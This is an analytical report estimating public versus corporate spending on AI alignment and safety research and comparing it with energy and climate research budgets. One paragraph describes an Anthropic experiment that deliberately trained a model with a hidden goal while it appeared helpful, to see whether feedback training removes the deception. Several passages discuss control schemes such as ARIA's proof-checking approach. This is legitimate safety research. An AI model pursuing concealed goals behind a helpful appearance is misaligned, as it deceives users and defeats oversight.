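The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the subject by two questions. The first is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The second, known as control, is how to stop such actions when a system does attempt them. Even a fund with alignment in its name therefore pays for some control work, which falls outside the strict definition of alignment.

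The institute gives three examples of what it funded:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. Among other things they study what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
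- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method of training in which the results follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict what kind of model they will get.

Scientist AI is clearly alignment research, but the Stanford project is harder to classify. The institute funded it because predictable training might help developers steer models away from bad behaviour, though an ordinary machine-learning programme could have funded the same work.

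### How much of the Alignment Project is public money

The fund has 16 backers. Six are public bodies or depend heavily on public money: the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA and Canada's CIFAR. Four are technology companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services), and the other six are foundations and investment funds.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, so governments paid at most £21.4 million, or 79%. The actual government share is lower, because Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several others also contributed.

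Some of the support isn't grant money. Amazon offers computing, and private investors can buy stakes in for-profit applicants. It is unclear how much of either the £27 million includes. Equity should not be counted in a total for public research, because investors hope to get their money back.

CIFAR (2026) committed C$1 million (about £0.5 million) of Canada's contribution to four projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. Each project appears to receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The four are among sixteen projects in the Canadian institute's research programme, so the C$1 million is part of both Canada's C$50 million budget and the British-led fund. At the same rate, the other twelve projects would cost about C$2 million a year.

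### The Challenge Fund and the systemic safety grants

The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it offered universities and non-profits anywhere in the world between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, so it could support 25 to 100 projects. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists its four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. An equal split would give each area £1.25 million. One application window closed in August 2025, and Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, gives April 2026 as the start date, so spending probably runs over at least two financial years.

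The 2026 Budget created a similarly named fund, the £25 million AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund, to support British companies and researchers who build defences against hackers. According to Professional Security, it is part of the National Cyber Shield. Adding it to the institute's Challenge Fund would make the grant money appear six times larger, but most of the total would be for cyber defence.

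The systemic safety grants are older and address what happens when hospitals, banks, transport companies and other organisations start to depend on AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, invited British-based teams to apply in May 2024. Under AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), businesses and parts of government could take part as well as universities. More than 300 applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and after an expert panel assessed those, the institute chose 20 for awards of up to £200,000, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

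Twenty awards at the maximum would cost £4 million, which matches the first-phase budget listed on the grant website Granted AI. The projects were to run for about a year. Granted AI lists £8.5 million for the whole scheme, but totals should exclude the remaining £4.5 million until it is awarded.

The institute published the titles of all these grants. Going by the titles and the institute's short descriptions, only one is mainly about alignment. This Oxford project on "hard choices", led by Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, studies how an AI system should decide when neither option is clearly better.

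Eight others fit AI safety research more broadly. Three study how AI agents compete or cooperate with each other. The rest cover agents that operate computers, disinformation during security incidents, the investigation of AI accidents, confidential computing, and software that works out where somebody took a photograph.

The other 11 are about reliability, trust or the workplace. Their topics include the supervision of language models in clinics, AI in judicial decisions, synthetic data for self-driving cars, and training for people who work alongside machines. All 11 aim to prevent harm, so they meet a broad definition of AI safety research. But many researchers who worry about losing control of advanced systems would exclude them, because most of this work would be just as necessary if AI never became more capable.

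The three projects on interacting agents and the one on computer-operating agents could also be classed as alignment research, because all four study whether a system behaves as its designers intended. Including them would raise the alignment group from one project to five and its funding from £0.2 million to £1 million.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a larger budget than the other three British programmes combined. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives the figure as £59 million, almost four times the Alignment Project's launch budget. If the programme lasts four years, that averages just under £15 million a year.

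The aim is to get useful work from powerful AI systems without having to trust them. Researchers build a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and write down which outcomes the system must avoid. An AI system then proposes a course of action with evidence, ideally a proof, that the action avoids those outcomes. A simpler program, which people can understand and check, accepts or rejects the evidence.

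This method is closer to control than to alignment, because it restricts what a system can do without changing its goals. Much of the early work is on software for writing models and proofs, which engineers could use on a power grid with no advanced AI in it. There is still a good case for calling the work alignment research, because a system that can act only when its plan passes the check will do what its users specified. The method also addresses the situation that most alarms alignment researchers, where the AI is more capable than the people supervising it. The guarantee depends on the model of the world, however, and if the model of the grid omits a type of failure, the proof does not cover it.

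The £59 million counts as alignment research if funding is classified by purpose, but most of it counts as reliability and formal verification if funding is classified by method. This choice affects the British total more than any other single decision.

### The United States, Europe and Asia

The closest American equivalent is the National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It began in 2023 with a planned budget of $20 million, and the NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards later that year. Open Philanthropy and its associated foundation, Good Ventures, provided some of the money, so this programme too is only partly public. Grantees look for ways to guarantee that machine learning systems remain safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. These systems include robots and vehicles as well as language models, and most of the research fits reliability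 better than alignment.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded related work for longer. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme developed defences against inputs that trick a model, such as altered images. A later programme, AI Quantified, seeks mathematical guarantees about what a system can and cannot do. Both are useful to AI safety researchers, but the agency's main concern is whether soldiers can depend on the equipment.

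In July 2025 the White House called for public funding of research closer to alignment, a week before Britain announced its fund, as Transformer noted. The AI Action Plan proposed that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, but did not specify a budget.

European programmes mostly use the label "trustworthy AI". Through Horizon Europe, the EU supports the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies that works on certifying robustness, protecting privacy when several parties train a model together, and keeping people involved in decisions. Japan's science and technology agency has a programme on "trusted quality" AI systems, and India has similar projects on bias and deepfakes. All of this can fairly be called AI safety research,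 but very little of it tries to ensure that an advanced system pursues what its developers intend.

Overland and Sovacool found climate grants by searching for keywords, but this method would work badly for AI safety grants. A search for "alignment" would return papers on matching images to captions and miss a relevant project on whether AI systems should forget things.

### A low and a high total

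The table gives two estimates of yearly public spending on alignment grants. The low estimate includes half of the Alignment Project, on the assumption that governments paid that share, and the parts of the other institute schemes that are explicitly about alignment. The high estimate includes all of the Alignment Project except OpenAI's £5.6 million. It also includes research on control and AI agents, Safeguarded AI and the National Science Foundation's programme. Amounts are in millions of pounds, at $1.34 to the pound.

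| Programme | Announced total | Years assumed | Main category | Low, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 27 | 2 | Alignment and control | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Challenge Fund | 5 | 2 | Other AI safety | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Systemic safety grants, first phase | 4 | 1 | Reliability and trust | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Safeguarded AI | 59 | 4 | Disputed | 0 | 14.8 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | 15 | 4 | Reliability and trust | 0 | 3.7 |
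| Total | 110 | | | about 8 | about 31 |

The high total is about four times the low one, and Safeguarded AI accounts for more than 60% of the gap. The American programme and the private share of the Alignment Project each account for about £4 million of it. Classifying the two smaller schemes differently would barely change the totals.

The assumed periods affect the totals more. If researchers spent all the Alignment Project's money in one year, the low total would rise to about £14 million for that year. Without another round, it would fall below £1 million once the present grants end. Adding the programmes together also treats them as simultaneous, though most of the systemic safety projects were due to finish around the time the Alignment Project's began. Spending may therefore not have matched either total in any actual year.

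Worldwide public funding could exceed the high estimate, which leaves out DARPA, the EU, Japan and China. Under a broad definition, some of the research each of them funds could count as alignment research. The estimate also leaves out ordinary university funding, which pays the salaries of some professors who work on alignment.

The UK institute also employs its own alignment and control researchers, so grants are only part of the public effort. Dividing its £66 million budget equally among its seven research areas gives about £9 million for alignment, or £19 million for alignment and control together. Adding the grants gives a total of roughly £17 million to £50 million a year ($23 million to $67 million). Both ends of this range are somewhat too high because the institute pays for some of the grants from the same budget.

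Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to an analysis by Transformer, which discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. By the strict count, all these governments together gave less, about $10 million a year in grants.

### Alignment grants and general AI research

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, or £400 million a year. The low total for alignment grants equals about 2% of the annual figure, and the high total, without the American programme, equals about 7%. Neither percentage is a true share of UKRI's AI spending, because ARIA and the institute have separate budgets and the Alignment Project includes money from Canada, Australia and private donors.

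The £1.6 billion for general AI research is also a mixed sum, covering new methods, student training, and the use of AI in subjects such as medicine and materials science. Some of it will make systems more reliable, and a little may be alignment research under another name. If 5% of it were, that would be £20 million a year, more than twice the low total. Such projects would not appear in any count of alignment grants, because neither their funders nor their leaders would have called them alignment research.

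## How much of the research companies pay for

Companies spend about three times as much on energy research as governments do. Nobody can calculate the same ratio for AI safety research, because AI developers don't publish what they spend on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest to doing so by publishing the share of its research computing that went to safety in one week.

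### Corporate and venture money in energy

The IEA counts more than $160 billion of corporate energy research in 2024, compared with about $55 billion of public money. Corporate spending grew by 1% that year, the slowest rate since 2015 apart from the pandemic year of 2020. Carmakers spent about $85 billion, a little over half of the corporate total, on making vehicles more efficient or electric. Companies that supply energy or build its infrastructure, such as oil producers, solar manufacturers and grid companies, accounted for nearly all the rest.

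Investors put $27 billion of venture capital into young energy companies in 2025 in return for shares. This investment had fallen for three years in a row, partly because investors moved money to AI. Only some of the $27 billion pays for research. Early deals, often below $10 million, pay for prototypes and tests, while larger, later deals pay for demonstrations and first factories. The IEA counts only the early deals when it estimates how much research start-ups do.

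The IEA estimates corporate research spending from company accounts, mostly those of publicly listed companies. Companies report their total research spending but rarely divide it by technology, so the IEA generally assumes that the split matches their revenue. If a manufacturer spends $1 billion on research and earns 40% of its revenue from grid equipment, the IEA would assign $400 million to grids unless it had better information. This method works badly for new technology, because a product that isn't on sale yet earns no revenue. It also misses many private companies.

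The IEA has to estimate how much of carmakers' research concerns energy. Volkswagen, for example, spent an average of $23 billion a year on research between 2022 and 2024, which also paid for work on safety, comfort and automated driving. The estimate has little effect on the public share. If the $85 billion were a quarter too high, the public share of government and corporate research combined would rise from 26% to 28%.

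### Chinese companies in both totals

Chinese companies do 60% of the corporate research in energy supply and infrastructure, and several of the largest are state-owned. PetroChina, Sinopec, State Grid, China National Nuclear Corporation and China Three Gorges are all on the IEA's list of leading corporate spenders. Together they spent an average of $8.8 billion a year on research from 2022 to 2024.

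Because China's public total includes money from state-owned companies, some of this research may be in both totals.

### The public share of energy research

The table uses the figures for 2024, except for venture capital, which is for 2025. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Private money included | Public | Private | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate research | 55 | 160 | 26% |
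| Corporate research and venture capital | 55 | 187 | 23% |
| Corporate research without carmakers | 55 | 75 | 42% |
| Corporate research without carmakers, plus venture capital | 55 | 102 | 35% |

Excluding carmakers changes the government's share of research spending far more than adding venture capital does. The reason to exclude them is that much of their spending goes to developing their next car. But electric cars are one of the main ways to cut oil use, and the public total still includes money for vehicle batteries, so excluding only the carmakers' spending overstates the government's share.

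The Chinese double count matters less. If both totals included all $8.8 billion, removing it from the corporate total would raise the public share from 42% to 45%, and removing it from the public total would lower that share to 38%.

Energy receives about 9% of all research spending worldwide, public and private, but only about 5% of public research money in Europe and the United States. The IEA suggests that much of the gap could come from governments spending more on basic research, rather than from giving energy a lower priority than companies do.

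The IEA also warns against treating public and private dollars as equal. Most corporate research fixes or slightly improves existing products, while public money goes to riskier projects that take longer to produce results. Governments typically require companies to contribute to publicly funded projects, so some of the private money would not be spent without public funding.

### What AI companies disclose

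According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic published the figure on September 17, 2026. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures, so the 6% is safer to use. Soni describes the 12% as the safety share of research that AI systems carried out themselves. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as the top of a range that depends on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treats it as the share of research computing that AI-driven work used, whether or not it was for safety.

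Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing allows a rough estimate of that share in dollars. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, subtracts the cost of serving customers and free users and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is about $360 million for the half-year, or $710 million a year.

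The true figure could be much lower, because internal use of Claude includes ordinary office work by staff in sales or finance. If only half of the $5.93 billion was for AI research, the yearly estimate would fall to about $360 million. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation covers only computing, not researchers' pay. The estimate is also based on one week in July, which may not resemble the rest of the year.

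An estimate for 2025 is even less reliable. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If half to two-thirds of that went to research and internal use, and safety made up 6% of that part, as in July 2026, the company spent about $220 million to $290 million on computing for safety.

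OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable, so outsiders have tried other measures, such as the number of staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the leading companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people and each costs $1 million a year, which is a guess, the companies spend about $300 million a year on them, less than the lower estimate for Anthropic's safety computing alone. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that total doesn't show how many work on safety.

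Another measure is publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares how much safety research companies publish with their reputations for taking safety seriously. Its author, who thinks the safety share should be very high, describes the result as accurate but doubts that it captures what it is meant to measure. The main difficulty is that companies have good reasons to publish safety papers and equally good reasons to keep better training methods secret, so a count of papers probably overstates the share of money going to safety.

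Ratings of company behaviour are more common but contain no budgets. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Anthropic a C+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Why no audited figure exists

Accounting rules require companies to report their total research spending, which auditors check, but not to separate it by purpose. Anthropic told investors in a draft of its prospectus that safety work was "resource-intensive" but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company also runs its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

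The IEA can assign a manufacturer's research to grids or solar panels because the manufacturer sells those products. Its method would not work for AI safety because no AI company has separate revenue from alignment. Someone inside the company would have to classify the work, and much of it could count as either safety or other AI research.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that human judges prefer. This makes a chatbot better at following instructions, which customers pay for, and can also teach it to refuse a request for help with a weapon. The cost of this training could count as product development, safety or some of each. The cost of testing whether a model can hack into computers is also hard to classify if the company needs the result before it can release the model.

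Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so its 6% figure for safety is deliberately low. If another 6% of the computing served both purposes equally, a company with the opposite rule would report 12% for the same research. Two companies' percentages would therefore be hard to compare unless both used the same rule and an outsider checked how they had applied it.

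### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because this was a fixed quantity, it would be only 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold.

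The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told journalists that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and never delivered the promised 20%. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had not published accounts of how it used its computing power. The pledge does not show how much OpenAI spends on safety now.

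### A rough split for AI safety

The table gives the available estimates in millions of dollars a year. The figure for institutes includes the UK's, at its planned budget of £60 million, and the five others with known budgets. The range for grants runs from the strict count of alignment research to the broad one.

| Funder | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | 110 | Whole budgets, including policy work |
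| Government grants | 11–42 | Alignment and related research |
| Anthropic | 360–710 | Computing only |
| Other AI companies | Unknown | |
| Foundations | At least 12 | Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight grants, 2024 |

On these figures, governments pay between 14% and 29% of the total. The top of that range is close to the public share of energy research when carmakers are included. Both ends of the range are probably too high, because the table has no figures for the other AI companies. If those companies together spent as much as Anthropic, the public share would be between 8% and 17%. Counting public money that the estimates miss, especially in China, would raise the share.

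### Why the public share matters

The standard economic argument for public research money is that a company pays the whole cost of a discovery but gets only part of the benefit, because competitors can learn from it. Companies therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for society. Next-generation geothermal power, for example, was risky and slow. Private investors stayed away, and governments paid for nearly all the early work from the 1970s to the 2010s. Companies also tend to spend a steady share of their revenue on research, which leaves little for technologies that have no sales.

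Alignment research fits the argument well. If a company finds a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving their users and publishes it, every other developer can use it for free. If the company keeps the method secret, it gains an advantage, but its competitors' systems stay as dangerous as before.

The argument for public funding is weaker for research that customers will pay for. A bank won't buy an AI agent that deletes its records, so developers have their own reasons to make agents dependable. They have less reason to study harms that fall mostly on people who are not their customers.

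Some evidence of this pressure comes from Anthropic itself. In its draft prospectus, the company described the returns on its safety investments as unclear and said that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it must keep releasing them to stay competitive. Companies list risks exhaustively in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions. In its public filing in October, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That delay presumably cost it money. thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety,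 perhaps because it is addressed to investors.

Independence is a separate reason for public money, because a researcher on a government salary can report that a model is dangerous without hurting their employer's sales. A company decides what its own researchers test and which results it publishes. It can also abandon safety commitments under pressure from competitors. Anthropic had committed to hold back any new model it didn't know how to make safe, whatever its rivals did, but Fortune (2026) reported that it had dropped that commitment. The Future of Life Institute found in July that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful.

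Public funding does not guarantee that research is independent. The UK institute depends on companies for access to models before release, and OpenAI paid about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Governments also have their own interests. The Trump administration, for example, reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### Work that needs the companies' models

The usual reply is that only the companies have the models and computing power that much safety research needs. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an example from Anthropic in 2023. The researcher Evan Hubinger and his colleagues were building a version of Claude with a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing simply helpful. They wanted to know whether ordinary training with human feedback would remove the deception. Running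 such a test on an advanced model requires retraining it, which a customer who can only send it questions cannot do.

The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reported that Anthropic tells investors it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. That claim also justifies its business. Someone has to build the most capable systems for researchers to study them, but that doesn't mean each safety-minded company must build its own.

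The UK institute has priority access to shared machines worth about $2 billion. Anthropic spent about three times that on computing for training, research and internal use in six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimated, though, that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. So a government could buy more computing for safety research, but it would cost far more than today's institute budgets. Access to the models is harder to get, because money alone doesn't give a government the right to retrain a company's best system.

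Some AI safety research doesn't need access to the companies' own systems. The economists whom the Alignment Project pays to study incentives can work with theory, and other researchers can experiment on models that developers have released for anyone to download and modify. But results from those models may not hold for more capable ones, and checking whether they do requires testing the companies' own systems.

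One way to do this is to put outsiders inside the companies. Anthropic promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the 6%. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. Public money could pay the evaluators' salaries, so that they would depend on the company only for access.

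## The budgets set side by side

Governments spend about 500 times as much on energy research as on the AI safety institutes whose budgets are known. The ratio is about 24 in Britain, which has the best-funded institute, and about 800 in the United States.

### Currencies and years

Two of the five exchange rates used here come from reports of the same British pledge, an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Hürriyet Daily News converted it into $161 million, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted it into S$205.2 million. The pound was therefore worth $1.34 (161 ÷ 120) and the US dollar S$1.27 (205.2 ÷ 161). The Canadian, Australian and Indian rates below are rounded assumptions. If all three and the Singaporean rate were 10% wrong, the total would change by about $2 million.

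| Institute | Amount per year | Conversion | US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240m ÷ 4 = £60m | × 1.34 | 80 |
| United States | $10m | none | 10 |
| Singapore | S$50m ÷ 5 = S$10m | ÷ 1.27 | 8 |
| Canada | C$50m ÷ 5 = C$10m | × 0.70 | 7 |
| Australia | A$29.9m ÷ 4 = A$7.5m | × 0.66 | 5 |
| India | ₹204.6m ÷ 5 = ₹41m | ÷ 90 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | about 110 |

The British figure leaves out the extra £120 million, because HM Treasury did not say how many years it covers.

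The IEA reports energy research spending in 2024 dollars, while the AI budgets are in 2025 and 2026 prices. If American prices have risen 6% since 2024, the $55 billion would be about $58 billion today, and a ratio of 500 would become 530. The ratios below are not adjusted for inflation, because other errors are much larger.

### World ratios

The table divides world spending on energy research by four measures of public AI spending. The $43 billion is the 78% of energy research spending that goes to low-emissions technology. Unlike the strict figure for alignment research, the broad figure includes work on control and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Both figures include an estimated share of the UK institute's own budget, while the last column counts only grants explicitly for alignment.

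| Energy money per year | Institutes, $110m | Alignment research, broad, $67m | Alignment research, strict, $23m | Alignment grants only, strict, $11m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public energy research, $55,000m | 500 | 820 | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| Low-emissions part, $43,000m | 390 | 640 | 1,900 | 3,900 |

Leaving out fossil fuel research lowers each ratio by about a fifth. The definition of alignment research matters far more, since the strict count of grants gives a ratio six times as high as the broad count of all alignment research does. The columns overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

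Climate science has no row because nobody has a reliable world total for it.

### Three budgets under one government

For Britain and the United States, all three kinds of budget are available. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Energy research | 2,085 (2024/25) | about 8,000 (2024) |
| Climate science | 438 (2025/26) | 4,247 (2023) |
| AI safety institute | 88 (2025/26) | 10 (2026) |
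| Energy research ÷ institute | 24 | 800 |
| Climate science ÷ institute | 5 | 425 |

The British climate ratio involves no exchange rate because DSIT set both budgets in pounds for the same year. The Natural Environment Research Council's £327 million is about 5 times the institute's £66 million. The energy ratio is slightly less exact because the IEA converted British spending at 2024 rates, when the pound was worth less. At $1.28 to the pound, the institute's budget would be $84 million and the ratio would be 25.

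The research council also funds geology and ecology, but using the Met Office's budget instead gives a similar result. According to DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, the government will give the Met Office more than £1.4 billion over the four years from 2026/27, to keep Britain "at the forefront of climate science". The AI Security Institute was to receive £240 million over the same period, a ratio of 5.8. If the new £120 million also falls within those years, the ratio drops to 3.9 (1,400 ÷ 360). The Met Office's money also pays for weather forecasts and a supercomputer, so the ratio for climate science alone would be lower.

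The US figures closest in time are both appropriations for fiscal year 2026. NASA's Earth Science Division received $2,153 million and CAISI received up to $10 million, a ratio of at least 215 to 1. This comparison leaves out climate research at all other agencies.

These national ratios are more reliable than the world ones, mainly because the world ratio compares different sets of countries. The $55 billion includes China, Japan, France and the EU, but the $110 million includes none of them, because their institutes' budgets are unknown or, in the EU's case, mostly pay for regulation. Four countries have figures for both:

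- Energy research: 8,000 + 2,085 + 1,561 (Canada) + 125 (Australia) = $11,771 million
- AI safety institutes: 10 + 80 + 7 + 5 = $102 million
- Ratio: 11,771 ÷ 102 = 115

Nearly 80% of the world's energy research money comes from governments whose spending is missing from the AI safety total. Counting only the same countries for both cuts the ratio of energy research to AI safety spending from 500 to 115.

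Comparing budgets within one country also shows a choice that its government could make. The British Treasury can move money from energy research to the AI Security Institute, but nobody can move money from Chinese fusion research to CAISI.

The American energy figure is an estimate that could be wrong by a couple of billion dollars. Australia's ratio of 25 (125 ÷ 5) is close to Britain's only because Australia's energy figure omits the country's main funder of renewable technology. Canada's ratio is about 220 (1,561 ÷ 7).

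### Adding total energy spending and climate finance

The most quoted comparisons use totals much larger than research budgets. The IEA puts all government spending on energy at about $405 billion in 2025, or 1.4% of direct government expenditure. That total includes $135 billion for power generation and grids, $82 billion for public transport and $40 billion to help people buy low-emissions cars. It also includes spending on High Speed Two, a British railway.

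*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, from the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026), counts $2,008 billion of climate finance in 2024 and gives a preliminary estimate of $2,060 billion for 2025. Adding its estimates for power grids, metro systems and household spending on adaptation, most of which the count leaves out, would raise the 2024 total by 12% to about $2,250 billion. Governments directly provided only $140 billion of the $2,008 billion, less than half of what households spent on things like electric cars and heat pumps.

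| Wider total per year | Institutes, $110m | Alignment research, broad, $67m | Alignment research, strict, $23m | Alignment grants only, strict, $11m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate finance, $2,008,000m | 18,000 | 30,000 | 87,000 | 183,000 |
| Government energy spending, $405,000m | 3,700 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Climate finance is 183,000 times the strict count of alignment grants, the largest ratio in the comparison. The smallest is 3.9, between the Met Office's budget and that of the AI Security Institute with its new funding. The first ratio is about 47,000 times the second, a difference of more than nine points on the 80,000 Hours neglectedness scale, where two points are a factor of ten.

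Three choices account for the gap. Using climate finance instead of energy research multiplies the ratio by about 37 (2,008 ÷ 55). Counting only alignment grants instead of whole institutes multiplies it by 10. The remaining factor of nearly 130 comes from comparing world energy research with all the institutes, rather than one British climate budget with one British institute. The choice of country and field changes the ratio more than the choice between total finance and research budgets, which gets most of the attention in this argument.

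### Shares of GDP

Dividing both budgets by GDP makes countries of different sizes comparable without changing the ratio between them in any one country. The table shows how many dollars governments spend per $1 million of GDP, assuming world GDP of roughly $110 trillion and American GDP of $29 trillion.

| | Energy research | Climate science | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 500 | unknown | 1 |
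| United Kingdom | 570 | 120 | 24 |
| United States | 280 | 150 | 0.3 |
| Canada | 700 | unknown | 3 |
| Australia | 70 | unknown | 3 |

The United States spends about half as much of its GDP on energy research as Britain does, and slightly more on climate science. But its AI safety institute, CAISI, receives about one-seventieth of the British share. The two countries' ratios are so far apart mainly because CAISI's budget is small, not because American energy funding is generous. To match Britain's share of GDP, the United States would have to give CAISI about $700 million a year. Matching Britain's share of public spending would take half that, $350 million, partly because federal spending excludes state spending, which covers much that Britain funds nationally.

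### Cumulative spending

Energy research has been a government programme for half a century, and the institutes began in 2023. The IEA's series for its members goes back to 1974. It is possible to put a ceiling on the sum of those 51 years, because members' spending passed its 1980 peak only recently and their national budgets had risen for eight years in a row by 2024, according to GreenTech Lead. Members and the EU together spent $32.1 billion in 2024 (26.8 + 5.3). If they had spent that much every year since 1974, the total would be $1.6 trillion:

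51 × $32.1 billion = $1,637 billion

They spent less than that in most years. If the average year was half the 2024 level, the total is about $820 billion. The average could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters of that level, which gives a range of $550 billion to $1.2 trillion.

The calculation for AI safety up to the end of November 2026 is short enough to show in full. It assumes that each institute spent its money evenly.

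| Programme | Calculation | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | (£100m + £66m + ⅔ of £60m) × 1.34 | 276 |
| US institute | 3 × $10m + $10m loan | 40 |
| Singapore | 4 years × S$10m ÷ 1.27 | 31 |
| Canada | 2 years × C$10m × 0.70 | 14 |
| Australia and India | 1 year and under 3 years | 6 |
| Safeguarded AI | half of £59m × 1.34 | 40 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | planned total | 20 |
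| Total | | about 430 |

On these figures, governments have spent about 1,900 times as much on energy research since 1974 as on AI safety (820,000 ÷ 430), with a range of 1,300 to 2,900. The ratio for a single year is about 290 (32,100 ÷ 110), so counting past spending makes AI safety look six or seven times more neglected. The right weight for older spending is debatable. Much of it went to nuclear power, and some of what those scientists learned is out of date. But the laboratories, trained researchers and published results from earlier decades still help energy researchers today, and AI safety has very few of these to build on.

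### Growth

World spending on energy research rose 70% between 2015 and 2024, or about 6% a year, although growth has since stalled. The UK institute's budget has grown faster but less steadily. If the first £100 million covered two years and the new money covers three, it would double from £50 million in 2023/24 to £100 million in 2027/28, or about 19% a year, despite a dip in 2026/27. CAISI's appropriation has not changed in three years.

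If all the institutes grew at 19% a year and energy research at 6%, the world ratio of 500 would halve about every six years. It would take more than two decades to fall to Britain's present ratio of 24.

A field that began near zero can show high percentage growth from small increases, so it helps to look at the amounts as well. Energy research budgets grew by an average of $2.5 billion a year between 2015 and 2024, about 23 times the combined annual budget of the institutes. The IEA reports that US federal energy research funding fell by 8% in 2025, or about $640 million, which equals 64 years of CAISI's current appropriation. Between 2021 and 2024, Britain increased its yearly energy research budget by $538 million, six times what it gives the AI Security Institute.

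Climate finance grew by about 15% a year from 2019 to 2024, more than twice as fast as energy research, so comparisons based on climate finance have differed increasingly from those based on research budgets. Abraham and colleagues expect climate finance to grow by only about 2.5% in 2025.

### How wrong the ratios could be

The table starts from the world ratio of 500 and changes one input at a time.

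| Change | Division, US$ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The pound is worth 10% more | 55,000 ÷ 118 | 470 |
| EU money left out | 49,700 ÷ 110 | 450 |
| China's energy budget is $13bn, not $19bn | 49,000 ÷ 110 | 450 |
| The EU adds $9bn of late awards, as it did for 2023 | 64,000 ÷ 110 | 580 |
| The UK institute gets an extra £40m a year | 55,000 ÷ 164 | 340 |
| Countries with unknown AI budgets spend twice as much as the known ones | 55,000 ÷ 330 | 170 |
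| Only 35% of the institutes' money pays for research | 55,000 ÷ 38.5 | 1,430 |

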